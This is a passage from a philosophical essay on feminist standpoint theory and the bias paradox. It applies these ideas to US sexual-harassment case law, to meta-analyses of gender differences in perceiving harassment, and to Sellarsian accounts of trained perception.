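Lukács had made a similar complaint about the German philosopher Heinrich Rickert. Rickert held that a historian who gets his facts right can judge what is important by the values of his own community without being arbitrary. Lukács replied that this only moves the arbitrariness from the historian to the community's values, which nobody is then supposed to investigate.

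A hypothetical survey from 1973 helps explain Harding's remedy. Researchers ask women why they left their jobs and let them choose from pay, hours, marriage, children and "personal reasons". A woman like Carmita Wood has to choose "personal reasons", the category New York State also used for her case. The researchers are not prejudiced against her and have followed every rule, and repeating the survey will give the same result however often it is done.

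Under Harding's procedure, the researchers would start from marginal lives by asking women who had left their jobs what had happened. They would then look for an assumption they all shared and had never examined, in this case that what a boss wants sexually from his secretary is a private matter and not a condition of her work. Finally, they would test that assumption like any other hypothesis. In practice, the women in Ithaca did the first step and most of the second, and the federal survey of 1980 covered much of the third.

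For Harding, research takes its questions from marginal lives, but the answers may well lie elsewhere, for example in the decisions of employers and officials. So she says that a man can and should start his thought from women's lives. She calls such starting points necessary but not sufficient for maximising objectivity. "Necessary" may be too strong, because she grants that research which starts elsewhere sometimes upsets a shared belief by luck. Her procedure would make such discoveries depend less on luck.

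Harding's proposal resembles the ideal that it opposes. Like Thomas Nagel, she asks inquirers to step back and treat their own view as one of the things to explain. She wants researchers to put themselves "on the same critical, causal plane" as whatever they study. In a later defence, *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, she says that a standpoint outside a discipline gives the distance needed to assess it. But Nagel seeks that distance by subtracting our own position, and Harding by looking at ourselves from somebody else's. Her way is more practical, because we can find out how personnel directors look to secretaries.

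Harding considers the obvious objection that we could keep neutrality as the goal and simply improve the method. She answers that this would suggest that human ideas can escape their place in history, and would treat true beliefs as if they had no social causes. She also finds it odd to tell researchers to use political commitments to reach value-neutral results. These replies are not very convincing. There is nothing odd about a trial using two partisan lawyers to reach an impartial verdict. The federal survey would not have existed without a political movement, but its figures are available to both sides. Harding does establish that neutral inquirers, even in large numbers, are not enough for objectivity.

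She also claims that values that advance democracy have systematically led to less distorted beliefs than other values have. This claim needs more evidence. She supports it with the many cases in which feminists exposed sexist assumptions in biology and social science, but we can't tell from these successes how often political commitment misled researchers. Philosophers also still argue about whether values corrupt evidence.

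### Which women?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists three controversies: false universalism, relativism and the bias paradox. The charge of false universalism, or essentialism, is that women's lives differ too much for there to be a single women's standpoint.

Collins's domestic workers are a problem for Hartsock's theory, because a white woman who employed a Black woman to cook, clean and mind the children had handed over much of the work that was supposed to produce a women's standpoint. In 1986 Harding pointed out a separate problem with the psychoanalytic part of the theory. The outlook that object relations theory attributed to women was very close to the one that some writers attributed to Africans, both men and women. If African men share this outlook, it can hardly come from being a girl brought up by a woman. Perhaps it comes from being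 subordinated, or perhaps both descriptions are stereotypes.

Harding replied that research should start from many different women's lives, none of them typical. She says explicitly that these lives are in some respects opposed to each other. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held the essentialist view, and reports that Hartsock and Smith were appalled that their Marxist arguments were read this way. But she admits that if essentialism appears anywhere, it is in Hartsock's use of psychoanalysis, which Hartsock hardly mentions in her rebuttals. The essentialist reading is also easy to understand. Changfoot (2004), in a paper entirely about Hartsock's theory, describes the aim of such work as a basis for women's knowledge "that is distinct from men".

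The history of sexual harassment supports the reply. Paulette Barnes came to her complaint through race discrimination, while the women at the Ithaca speak-out came to theirs by comparing offices and restaurants. Frieda Myers's experience in a Kentucky mine did not fit the picture of a boss who wants sex. Each could see something the others might have missed, and explaining this does not require an outlook common to all women.

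But the reply creates a problem. Harding calls the subject of feminist knowledge, meaning those who produce it, "multiple, heterogeneous, and contradictory". Inquiry can start from many positions, but if two groups reach contradictory accounts, at least one account is mistaken. Someone has to decide which, and marginality can't settle the question because both groups are marginal.

### Hekman and her four critics

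Susan Hekman, a political theorist, pressed this problem in 1997 in the journal Signs. She thought standpoint theory had fallen out of favour because Marxism was in disrepute, feminists had become much more interested in differences among women, and the theory seemed to clash with postmodernism. Her central objection was that its defenders keep promising a more objective account of society but "offer no argument as to why this is the case", as Wylie quotes her. If everyone's knowledge depends on their position, and women have many positions, why should we believe any one of them over the others? Hekman wanted to keep the theory and proposed treating standpoints as what the sociologist Max Weber called ideal types, deliberately simplified pictures that a researcher constructs for a purpose.

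*Signs* printed replies by Hartsock, Collins, Harding and Smith in the same issue. Smith said that Hekman had included her by mistake. Munro quotes her as writing that she was "not proposing a feminist standpoint at all" and that her work had "nothing to do with justifying feminist knowledge". She had offered sociologists a place to begin. Her reply answers Hekman's criticism of her own work, but it doesn't help anyone who does say that some standpoints lead to better knowledge.

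Hartsock thought that critics misread her because they did not know enough Marxism. She insisted that people achieve a standpoint rather than inherit it. Wylie finds a related complaint in all four authors, that critics keep reducing a standpoint to an individual's location. If standpoints are personal outlooks, there are as many of them as there are people, and relativism seems to follow. But domestic workers had similar experiences because employers treated them in similar ways. This limits how many standpoints there are, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones are reliable, since a whole group can be wrong, as Harding herself says about scientists.

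Harding replied in "Whose Standpoint Needs the Regimes of Truth and Reality?" Four years earlier, she had distinguished two kinds of relativism. Sociological relativism is the harmless observation that people believe different things. Judgmental relativism is the claim that their beliefs are equally valid, which she firmly rejects. The theory that women's wombs wander about when they take mathematics courses, she says, is not as true as its denial. She adds that judgmental relativism comes from dominant groups who, when they can no longer dismiss their critics, say that everyone's claims are valid for the people who make them. She may be right that people use relativism in this way, but knowing where it comes from doesn't tell us how to solve the problem it raises.

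Standpoint theorists could have answered Hekman better by pointing to the mechanisms they had already described. Smith had explained why professors overlook housework, and Collins had explained why servants hear secrets. These arguments show why some people would know more, without implying relativism, but they don't show that marginalised people know more about society in general.

### The bias paradox

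The philosopher Louise Antony gave a sharper version of the problem its name in 1993. Heikes (2004), in *The bias paradox*, describes it as a tension between objectivism and relativism. As *The bias paradox* sets it out, many feminists reject impartial objectivity but also want to say that the oppression of women is real. Without impartiality, at least as an ideal, they seem to have no principled way of choosing between their own view and that of someone who denies it. Applied to standpoint theory, the argument goes like this:

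1. All knowledge is socially situated, so every perspective is partial.
2. Some perspectives, in particular those of certain disadvantaged groups, are less partial and distorted than others.
3. Nobody can justifiably rank one perspective above another without a standard that is impartial between them.
4. If every perspective is partial, nobody has an impartial standard.
5. Therefore nobody can justifiably assert premise 2.

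Premises 1 and 2 do not contradict each other. Every map leaves something out, but some maps are much better than others. Engqvist (2020), in *Bias Paradox*, likewise argues that standpoint theories are not self-contradictory. The problem arises with premise 3, which turns a claim about how good perspectives are into a demand about how we could tell which are better.

The argument also gets some of its force from the word "partial", which can mean incomplete or biased. A street map that leaves out the hills is incomplete but not biased. If premise 1 means only that every perspective is incomplete, premise 4 does not follow, because an incomplete view might include a fair standard. But Harding means more than incompleteness. She thinks all human thought carries the marks of the community that produced it, and that presumably includes our standards for judging thought. So distinguishing the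 two senses weakens the paradox but does not remove it.

The Finnish philosopher Kristina Rolin proposed in 2006 to solve it with a contextualist theory of justification, which holds that people always justify their claims in a context where they take some things for granted. They can question any of these things if they have a reason to, but not all of them at once. To rank two perspectives, we need only a standard that nobody in the discussion has good reason to doubt, not one that is impartial between all possible perspectives. That amounts to rejecting premise 3. Rolin added that the claim of epistemic advantage becomes a testable hypothesis.

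This works well in some disputes about harassment. The trial judge and the appeals judges in Paulette Barnes's case considered the same allegations under the same statute, and they agreed that an employer must not treat a woman worse because of her sex. The appeals judges could therefore argue that the trial judge had missed the link between the superior's request and Barnes's job. People could see that this was the better account without stepping outside every perspective.

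It also shows how one might test the hypothesis. A researcher could ask waitresses and restaurant owners what happens to women who turn the owner down, then compare their answers with the records of hours, pay and dismissals. If the owners' answers match the records more closely, the waitresses have no advantage on this subject. The records are a reasonable check on both groups, each of which has its own position and interests.

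But the assumptions people in a context share may be what is wrong with it. In 1975 the judge in Corne v. Bausch and Lomb could treat a supervisor's advances as a personal matter because almost everyone around him did. A contextualist can say that he should have reconsidered once the two clerical workers gave him reasons. That answer works if such people get a hearing, which is one reason contextualism needs something like Harding's procedure.

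A harder case is the observer who accepts the payroll records and every other fact about the woman's position, but still doesn't think her vulnerability matters much. He may have another belief that commits him to caring about it, for instance if he would be outraged to see someone treat his daughter this way. If he has none, a contextualist must either say that he is justified in his context and the woman in hers, which is relativism about this question, or explain why his context is worse. Rolin's answer therefore removes the general paradox but leaves open whether people can justify the evaluative part of a judgment to someone who doesn't share that evaluation.

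Other answers face the same difficulty. Antony accepted that everyone has biases, and called a bias good if it leads people towards the truth and bad if it leads them away from it. A doctor's training is a good bias because it makes her notice some symptoms and ignore others. Rolin later described the paradox in similar terms in *Philosophy of Science*, as the problem of criticising harmful biases while acknowledging beneficial ones. According to an encyclopedia article, *Feminist Epistemology*, standpoint theorists refuse to dismiss a belief merely because someone's social location explains it. They are right, since medical school explains the doctor's beliefs without discrediting them. But we trust medical training because we have seen what happens to patients, and it is much less clear what results we could use to test a bias about what matters morally.

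Heikes argues that this problem arises for anyone who gives up absolute impartiality, not just standpoint theorists, and most philosophers of science have given it up in some form.

### Wylie's restatement

Three years before Rolin's paper, Alison Wylie published a version of standpoint theory with much weaker commitments. She starts by excluding the two ideas that had caused most of the trouble for the theory. A standpoint theory must not assume that women, or any other group, share an essence, and it must not claim that people in a certain position automatically know more or know better.

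Wylie then answers Hekman's question about objectivity by separating the objectivity of inquirers, who are supposed to be neutral and dispassionate, from that of the claims they make. She applies the word to claims, which are objective to the extent that they have certain virtues, such as fitting the evidence, being consistent with themselves and with other things we know, and explaining a lot. People can't maximise all of these at once. A study of one restaurant may fit the evidence there in great detail but be little use for understanding any other, while a national survey covers far more workplaces but tells us less about each. Which virtues count most depends on the purpose of the inquiry.

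Wylie treats it as an open question whether neutral people produce the most objective claims. She thinks they sometimes do, because emotional distance can help someone see how things work. In other cases, people with a stake in the matter do better, because they look for evidence that nobody else thought worth collecting. So to judge who is likely to know more about a particular subject, we need evidence about how those people came to their beliefs. Her position rests on contingent advantage, which comes from differences in experience, motive or contacts that others could overcome. An in-principle advantage would be one that outsiders could never gain.

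Wylie's main example is Blanche, a Black domestic worker who solves a murder in Barbara Neely's novel *Blanche on the Lam*. The family she works for talks in front of her as if she weren't there, and she sees their rubbish and runs their errands. When something puzzles her, she asks Miz Minnie, who hears about the town's white families from other domestic workers and can tell her about this family's debts and feuds. Because misjudging an employer could have serious consequences for her, Blanche has become very good at reading character. Unlike the family, she has no wish to think well of them.

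Each of these is a believable source of knowledge, and none depends on Blanche's being virtuous or oppressed as such. But Neely decided who committed the murder and that Blanche would work it out. A novel can show how an advantage would arise, but not how often real domestic workers are right about their employers.

Wylie also describes limits that are just as important. Drawing on the philosopher Uma Narayan, she notes that oppression often keeps people from education and information. Workers in a Mexican export factory may know exactly how managers speed up the line, but not why the company moved there from West Virginia or whether it is about to leave for Indonesia. Connie Korbel similarly understood her own employer, but not how common such behaviour was.

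Wylie's real-world example is archaeology. Women pushed the discipline to study gender and, in doing so, challenged sexist assumptions in nearly every part of it. Yet almost half of those who attended the first conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, said they had no connection with feminism. Wylie's explanation is that they belonged to the first generations in which women made up more than 20% of archaeologists, and that their presence made it harder to take the usual ideas about men's and women's roles for granted. If so, a social location can be an advantage even without a standpoint, and some of these women developed a feminist standpoint only later, through the work. This is in tension with the achievement thesis, which philosophers have recently debated again. The explanation is plausible, but other things were also changing in those years, including feminism outside archaeology,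 which may have affected even people who wanted nothing to do with it.

Wylie's 2012 address keeps the restated view that marginalised people "may, in fact, be better" knowers, and Wylie and Sismondo (2015), in *Standpoint Theory, in Science*, say that such people may be better positioned to understand social relations. Hardly anyone would deny that marginalised people "may" know more about something, and no study could refute it. The theory can be tested only when somebody names the people and the subject, for example by saying that waitresses can predict better than owners what happens to women who complain.

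Wylie claims less for standpoints than Lukács did. She denies that any class or group is uniquely placed to understand society as a whole, and that anyone can say in advance that gender will be the most important difference in a given inquiry. Her version is also less distinct from empiricism. If we judge standpoints by how well the resulting claims fit and explain the evidence, standpoint theory looks a lot like empiricism with more attention to who collects the evidence. Wylie accepts this fairly readily and treats the two as complementary.

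Wylie also drops the claim that some facts can be known only from certain positions. Blanche knows more than the family because she has better evidence and more practice in using it. A guest who had heard the same conversations, talked to Miz Minnie and learned to read people as well as Blanche would be just as likely to find the murderer. Such a guest may be very hard to find, but Wylie's account doesn't rule one out.

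## Who recognises harassment: courts and surveys since 1991

If recognising harassment depends on a person's position, men and women should judge the same conduct differently, at least on average. If people have to work through an experience before they understand it, some women who have encountered the conduct will not call it harassment. Researchers have tested both predictions on large samples. American judges meanwhile based a legal test on the first prediction.

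### The reasonable woman

In 1986 Kerry Ellison and Sterling Gray were revenue agents for the Internal Revenue Service in San Mateo, California. According to Abdel Aziz's case brief *Ellison v. Brady*, Gray asked her out several times and she accepted once. He later gave her a note saying he had cried over her. She walked off, and he followed her as she left the building. Her supervisor, Bonnie Miller, saw the note and called his behaviour sexual harassment. While Ellison was away on a training course, Gray mailed her a long letter in which he wrote about watching her from a distance.

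The trial judge thought the episode trivial and dismissed Ellison's claim. In 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision, two to one. The two judges in the majority thought that a woman in Ellison's place could reasonably be frightened, though they could see why someone might find Gray harmless, since he had threatened nobody and had offered to leave her alone if she wished. Women are far more often victims of rape and sexual assault than men are, so they have reason to wonder whether mild conduct is the start of something worse. A man who has never had to wonder about this may see nothing threatening in the letter.

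The court therefore asked whether a reasonable woman would find the conduct severe or pervasive enough to alter her working conditions. It said that a sex-blind test usually favours men's view and "tends to systematically ignore the experiences of women" (quoted in UNC School of Government, 1993). The word "reasonable" protected employers from liability for the reactions of an unusually sensitive employee.

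Both judges in the majority were men, as was Damon Keith, who had proposed the same test in a 1986 dissent. They described in some detail a danger they said men tend to overlook, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only women can recognise it. Albert Stephens, the dissenting judge in Ellison's case, used much the same point against the new test. He thought that men can be expected to understand what women face, and that one standard should apply to everybody.

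Feminists also criticised the test. Haag (1993), in *The Reasonable Woman Standard*, argued that it perpetuates sex discrimination. The worry is that a court that speaks of "the" reasonable woman suggests that women react alike, and perhaps that they are easily upset. A woman who doesn't react in the expected way may then have trouble convincing a jury that she was a victim.

Others thought the test was unfair to men because it left them to guess how women would take a remark. The Ellison majority accepted that a man might break the law with a compliment he meant kindly. The objection has little force in Gray's case, since he wrote to Ellison even after she had walked away from him. It is stronger for a first remark, before anyone has had a chance to object.

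The reasonable woman test is also difficult to apply to male jurors, because it makes sense only if they can work out how the conduct looks to a reasonable woman. A juror who can't will probably fall back on stereotypes. But if men can work this out, being a woman is not a condition of knowing it, and the instruction only reminds them to make the effort.

### From "woman" to "position"

In 1993 the Supreme Court considered whose view should count. Teresa Harris was a manager at an equipment rental company in Nashville. Its president had told her "You're a woman, what do you know" and suggested that they go to a Holiday Inn to negotiate her raise. The trial court thought it a close case. It agreed that some of his remarks would offend a reasonable woman, but ruled against Harris because it did not think them severe enough to do serious psychological harm. She lost because of how much harm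 the court required, even though it had judged the remarks from the perspective that the Ellison court recommended.

In *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back in an opinion by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. The Court took what it called a "middle path", under which the conduct must be worse than merely offensive but need not cause a psychological injury. The victim must find the environment abusive, and it must also be "objectively hostile or abusive", meaning that a reasonable person would find it so.

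The opinion explains "objective" by mentioning a person's response, which is unusual for anyone who thinks objectivity excludes people's responses. This sense is much closer to Alice Crary's account of green as a tendency to look green to suitable viewers. On the Court's definition, an office can be hostile even if the president and all his staff think it is great fun. But we still need to know what makes someone a suitable observer. A person who understands what Harris stood to lose by complaining may find the office hostile, while an equally sensible person who has never thought about it may not.

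In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services, Inc* (1998), the Court held that Title VII covers harassment between people of the same sex. Joseph Oncale had complained that other men on his oil-rig crew sexually humiliated him. Scalia wrote that the severity of harassment depends on how it would look to "a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position, considering all the circumstances". The Los Angeles Times' *Same-Sex Harassment Illegal, Says High Court* reports his example of a professional football coach who regularly smacks a player on the buttocks. The coach is not harassing the player, but he may be in trouble if he does the same to his secretary, male or female.

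The smack is the same movement in both cases, but the cases differ in what it means on a football field, in the coach's power over the secretary and in what the secretary can safely say to him. A juror of either sex can learn all of this. "Position" in this wording therefore means the plaintiff's circumstances, which may include her sex. This avoids suggesting that all women think alike, and it gives Oncale a test that fits him. Jurors must still decide how much weight to give each circumstance, though, and observers who know all the circumstances can still disagree about that.

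Both rulings still stand. The Congressional Research Service's *Sexual Harassment and Employment Discrimination Under Title VII* (2026), updated in June 2026, gives "severe or pervasive" as the Supreme Court's test. On 22 January 2026, the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 to rescind its 2024 guidance on workplace harassment (EEOC, 2026). Boyle (2026) explains in *Federal* that a federal court had already thrown out key sections of the guidance, holding that the agency had exceeded its authority on sexual orientation and gender identity. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, said at the meeting that her colleagues could have removed the parts they disliked and kept the rest (Michigan Public, 2026). The vote did not change the law that courts apply, including the wording of *Oncale*.

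### How far apart are women and men?

The Ellison majority assumed that women and men see sexual conduct at work quite differently. *Gender and the definition of sexual harassment*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies, describes the court as implicitly relying on social science for this assumption. But nobody had yet pooled the studies to measure the difference.

Rotundo, Nguyen and Sackett (2001), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Gender Differences in Perceptions of Sexual Harassment*, pooled 62 studies with 33,164 participants in 66 separate samples. They included only studies that asked people whether some conduct was sexual harassment, not those that asked how serious or inappropriate it was. For each sample they calculated *d*, the women's average rating minus the men's, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ). The average *d* was 0.30, with women more inclined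 to see harassment. An earlier meta-analysis by Blumenthal, which also included ratings of seriousness, found an average of 0.35.

If women's and men's ratings form bell curves of the same width, a *d* of 0.30 means that the curves overlap by about 88%. About 62% of women give a higher rating than the average man, and about 38% of men give a higher rating than the average woman. In a randomly chosen pair of one woman and one man, the woman will see more harassment about 58% of the time, only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance.

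Rotundo and colleagues also sorted the conduct into seven kinds. The overlaps in the last column assume bell curves of equal width.

| Conduct | Example | *d* | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual touching | Kissing or embracing the target | 0.36 | 86% |
| Derogatory attitudes to a whole sex | Sex-stereotyped jokes | 0.34 | 87% |
| Derogatory attitudes to the target | Belittling her competence | 0.33 | 87% |
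| Pressure for dates | Asking again after she has refused | 0.28 | 89% |
| Sexual propositions | Proposing an affair | 0.18 | 93% |
| Sexual coercion | Threatening punishment unless she has sex | 0.18 | 93% |
| Non-sexual touching | A congratulatory hug | 0.14 | 94% |

Catharine MacKinnon's argument would lead us to expect some of this. When a supervisor tells a woman she will lose her job unless she sleeps with him, the threat is explicit. When he keeps asking her to dinner, an observer has to think about what might happen if she keeps refusing, and women may have had more occasion to think about it. But sexual touching doesn't fit this explanation very well, because it is one of the least ambiguous items on the list and yet has the largest gap. Rotundo and colleagues pass on the suggestion that men are more likely to take such touching as a compliment and women as a threat, which is plausible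 but explains the gap only after the fact.

The results also varied a lot between studies. In a 1985 survey by Barbara Gutek, which Rotundo and colleagues cite, 89% of women and 59% of men regarded sexual touching as harassment. If women's and men's ratings follow bell curves of equal width and everyone applies the same cut-off, those percentages correspond to a *d* of about 1.0, far above the average *d* across studies for that kind of conduct. Even so, most of the men recognised it as harassment, as did all but about one in nine of the women.

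This is strong evidence against exclusive access by gender. If only women could recognise harassment, the curves for men and women should hardly overlap in clear cases. A defender of exclusive access could reply that men who answer correctly are only repeating what women have told them. Some probably are, and a man who has had company training may know which answer the trainers want. But many of the studies described incidents the participants had never heard of, and classifying a new incident takes more than remembering a list, because one has to apply the concept.

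The studies are a weaker test of the more modest claim that women have an advantage than they look, because participants did not have to notice anything for themselves. A questionnaire item such as "repeated requests for a date after refusal" already mentions the refusal, which a colleague across the office might have missed. Kate Harps's personnel director would have had no trouble recognising harassment if a questionnaire had spelled out the link between the end of Harps's relationship with her boss and his complaints about her typing. If women's experience mainly helps them notice such connections, women and men may differ more in real offices than in their questionnaire answers.

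The studies also provide no direct evidence about standpoints, because they compare women with men rather than people who have achieved a standpoint with people who haven't. A better test would compare people of the same sex who have and haven't taken part in something like the Ithaca meetings.

In *An Updated Examination of Gender Differences in Sexual Harassment Perception* (2024), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues pooled 72 results from 27,767 people and found an average difference between men and women of *d* = 0.33, practically the same as in 2001. They also gave people the questionnaires from two older studies. Both women and men saw more harassment than the earlier participants had, but the gap between them had not changed.

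So men's judgments can change a good deal while they remain men, which again suggests that they could have recognised whatever they were missing. But the higher ratings don't prove that people now notice harm they used to overlook, because ratings would also rise if people were using the word "harassment" more broadly.

The averages also suggest a rough limit to what a "reasonable woman" instruction could achieve. If the instruction made men judge exactly as women do, the share of men finding harassment would rise from 50% to about 62% in a borderline case, and from 90% to about 94% in a clear one. Rotundo and colleagues concluded that their findings do not strongly support the reasonable woman standard.

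That conclusion is right if the standard was meant to correct for a wide difference of opinion. But a shift from 50% to 62% could decide some close cases. The Ellison majority had also argued that women were better able to recognise the danger. If that is true, a court would have reason to prefer women's view however small the gap was.

### Women who report the conduct but not harassment

The average woman's judgment doesn't show how widely women differ from each other, including in what they say about their own lives. Researchers have surveyed women about harassment in two ways. Some list kinds of behaviour and ask whether each has happened to the respondent, while others ask her directly whether she has been sexually harassed.

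Ilies, Hauserman and colleagues (2003), in *Reported Incidence Rates of Work-Related Sexual Harassment in the United States*, found that the direct question produces much lower figures. They pooled 55 random samples with more than 86,000 respondents in total. On average, 58% of women reported potentially harassing behaviour at work, while 24% reported sexual harassment. Surveys without random samples gave substantially higher figures, as one would expect from the Redbook questionnaire. Harassment was more common in organisations with large differences in power between levels, which supports MacKinnon's emphasis on power at work.

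Some of the women who reported behaviour on the list but not harassment will have judged their own situation correctly. The listed behaviours are only "potentially" harassing, and can include a single crude joke that the woman found funny. The figures therefore don't show that more than half of harassed women fail to realise it.

Others may have found the behaviour unwelcome but kept the word "harassment" for something worse. Some may have known it was harassment but preferred not to describe themselves as victims, even on an anonymous form. Some will have been like Connie Korbel, who understood her employer but saw the wider pattern only at the speak-out. Of these, the achievement thesis predicts only cases like Korbel's. The gap of 34 percentage points fits the thesis and is not what we would expect if going through harassment automatically brought knowledge of it. But we can't tell how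 many of those women are in Korbel's position.

A researcher could help distinguish learning from group pressure by following women over time. She would record in detail what happened to each of them at work and whether they called it harassment, then ask again after some of them had spent several months comparing experiences with colleagues. If the discussions made women relabel everything, including jokes they had enjoyed, that would look like group pressure. If they relabelled mainly the incidents in which somebody had lost pay or a job for refusing, it would look much more like learning.

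Lists can also miss harassment. After Harps stopped seeing her boss, he arguably did nothing that would appear on a list of sexual behaviours. She might have ticked no boxes and still have answered yes to the direct question after the speak-out.

### A difference in judgment is not a difference in accuracy

Suppose that women call 60 out of 100 described incidents harassment, and that men call 50 of those 60 harassment and none of the others. The men have missed ten cases if all 60 are harassment, but the women have raised ten false alarms if only the men's 50 are. The survey results would be the same either way, so they can't show whether someone who sees more harassment is better at telling it from flirting or needs less evidence before using the word.

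To find out whether women or men judge harassment more accurately, a researcher would have to know which incidents were harassment without relying on the opinions she is testing. She can't use court verdicts, because judges and jurors are among the people whose perception is in doubt. She can't use the complainants' own judgements either, because most complainants are women, so women would probably come out as the better judges whether or not they are. If she used a panel of experts, she would need a reason to trust them.

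Testing the parts of the judgment separately is more promising. MacKinnon's definition mentions unwanted sexual requirements and unequal power. A researcher could collect real incidents and ask each employee, in confidence and at the time, whether she wanted the attention. Over the next two years, the researcher could record what happened to the pay, shifts and jobs of those who refused. Men and women, with and without relevant experience, could then be shown the beginning of each incident and asked to predict whether the attention was wanted and what happened afterwards. A group that predicted both more accurately would have a real epistemic advantage, and everyone could see that it did. Saying "unwanted" more often, without being better at telling wanted advances from unwanted ones, would show only a lower threshold for giving that answer.

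The Ellison majority's claim about danger can partly be checked in the same way, by finding out how often men who write such letters go on to follow or attack the woman. Suppose one in fifty do. Someone who guessed one in ten thousand would be badly wrong, and if men tend to guess too low and women don't, then women know something about the danger that men don't.

But two judges could both accept the figure of one in fifty and still disagree about the case. One thinks a small risk is part of working with other people, while the other thinks it intolerable that Ellison has to sit twenty feet from Gray every day and wonder what he will do. Personnel files and crime statistics can't settle which of them is right. If the first judge is missing something, it is how much living with that risk matters, and testing his predictions wouldn't reveal this because they would be accurate.

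## The argument from trained perception, 2002 to 2008

The surveys can't show whether a person who sees more harassment is seeing more accurately. Between 2002 and 2008 the philosophers Quill Kukla, who then published as Rebecca Kukla, and Laura Ruetsche worked on the more basic question of whether one person can be entitled to a belief when another, who has watched the same scene and reasoned just as well, is not. If that is impossible, the first observer of MacKinnon's supervisor has no better grounds for her belief than the second observer has, whatever the survey results.

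### The assumption under attack

In *Objectivity and Perspective in Empirical Knowledge* (2006), Kukla challenges an assumption about warrant, which is whatever entitles a person to a belief. According to Kukla, epistemologists generally think that a warrant available to anyone must be available to everyone who receives the relevant causal inputs, such as the light and sound that reach the senses, and who is able and willing to reason properly. The assumption is based roughly on the idea that an objective view does not depend on a particular perspective.

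The sceptic can use this case. The two observers saw and heard the same things for months, and neither is stupid. If what they saw entitles her to believe that the supervisor is harassing the woman, it entitles him to believe it too. But he has thought it over carefully and finds nothing that would justify the belief. The sceptic concludes that she has no justification either, without needing to find a mistake in her reasoning.

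There is also some reason to accept the assumption. Toole, in *Demarginalizing Standpoint Epistemology* (2020), calls it "aperspectivalism" and quotes the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who connects evidence with "rational convergence of opinion", since people can come to agree by sharing evidence. Toole also mentions a case that Laurence BonJour published in 1980, in which a man finds himself believing, through a clairvoyant power, that the president is in New York. Nobody else can examine whatever evidence the power supplies. Most of us would say that he isn't entitled to his belief, even if it is true, and the assumption explains why. Anyone who rejects the assumption needs another reason to deny that he is entitled to it.

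### Sellars on seeing that something is so

A radiologist and her patient look at the same scan of his chest, and the same light reaches their eyes. He sees grey smudges, while she sees that one of them is a tumour. He can't reach her conclusion by thinking harder about the smudges. He might guess that he has a tumour, but only she is entitled to believe it on the basis of looking at the scan.

Kukla explains how this is possible using an account of perception that the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars published in 1956. Sellars distinguishes having a sensation from knowing something. A green tie produces a sensation in a baby as well as in an adult, but the baby does not thereby know that the tie is green. He rejected the view that sensory input gives us knowledge before we have any concepts, calling it the "myth of the given". His followers can still accept that the senses contribute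 something. Schellenberg (2006), in *Sellarsian Perspectives on Perception and Non-Conceptual Content*, argues that something is given to us in perception, although we can be conscious only of what our concepts have already structured.

To see *that* the tie is green, a person has to respond to it with the concept "green". Children learn this from people who correct them until they can give the right word without reasoning. O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, calls such responses "noninferential", meaning that the perceiver does not work them out from premises. But she must know a good deal to have the concept at all, including that colours are hard to judge in poor light.

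Sellars illustrates this with John, a necktie seller who has only ever seen his ties in daylight. When he gets electric lighting, he shows a customer a tie and says it is green. The customer takes him outside, where the tie is blue. John eventually learns not to trust his first response under the new lamps, and to say that the tie merely looks green. This changes what he is entitled to say on the basis of looking, although his eyes work as they did before.

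The last step is Sellars's claim that a person who knows something by observation must also know "general facts of the form 'X is a reliable symptom of Y'" (quoted in *Butler and Postanalytic Philosophy*). A thermometer has no such knowledge, though it responds reliably to heat. John must know that his calling something green in daylight is a good sign that it is green.

This condition excludes the clairvoyant, who has no reason to think his hunches about the president are reliable. Suppose he had written down 500 of them and all had turned out true. We would probably start to believe him, although we still couldn't examine his evidence or have such hunches ourselves. So the trouble was that he had no grounds for trusting his hunches, not that the rest of us lacked access to them.

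Kukla concludes that inquirers can have "contingent properties and perspectives" that give them warrants and objective knowledge that others lack. The radiologist's training is one such property, though whether the smudge is a tumour does not depend on it.

A defender of the original assumption could say that the radiologist gets different inputs because she knows where to look. But if the patient looked at the same spots in the same order, he would still see smudges. The defender could instead say that the patient isn't reasoning properly, but this absurdly implies that everyone who has not studied radiology is being irrational. Perhaps the best reply is that the radiologist is making a very fast inference, from features such as a ragged edge to the conclusion that there is a tumour. The patient could then draw the same inference if he had the same premises.

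Anil Gupta has raised objections to Sellars's theory, and *Gupta on Sellars's Theory of Perception* defends it as a workable account. Kukla's conclusion doesn't seem to depend on who is right. Even if the radiologist infers the tumour from the ragged edge, she has to see that the edge is ragged in the relevant way, and the patient would need training to see that. An untrained person who receives the same light and reasons correctly lacks the warrant on either theory.

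Sellars's account also has a problem, because we seem to need observations to learn that our observations are reliable. In *Sellars's Two Responses to Skepticism*, Klemick finds two separate arguments in Sellars for trusting perception anyway. One is that our thoughts could not be about the world unless our perceptual beliefs were likely to be true. If this argument works, it justifies some confidence in perception generally, but it doesn't show whether to trust a particular trained response, such as a dowser's feeling that there is water underground.

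### Second nature, and whether gender could shape it

Sandra Harding had called for a theory of knowledge that pays systematic attention to the gender of knowers. Some critics accused her of a "mad form of the genetic fallacy", the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. Ruetsche and Kukla replied in *Contingent Natures and Virtuous Knowers* (2002) that feminists like Harding wanted to broaden the idea of rationality rather than abandon it.

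Ruetsche developed that idea in *Virtue and Contingent History* (2004), and again in a shorter essay, *Virtue and Contingent History: Engineering Science*. She starts from Aristotle's view that people are not born virtuous but can acquire virtue through habit. Virtue then becomes second nature, a capacity to respond well that a person has only because of how her life happened to go. John McDowell had applied this to moral perception, and Ruetsche applies it to science. She adds that people exercise such a capacity without following general rules, and can still be responding to something real when they do. On this view, a person's upbringing affects whether she can recognise cruelty but does not determine what is cruel.

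Her scientific example comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who says that Caroline Herschel, an astronomer who began finding comets in the 1780s, could recognise one "at once". Everybody else, except possibly her brother William, had to track a suspected comet across the sky before deciding what it was.

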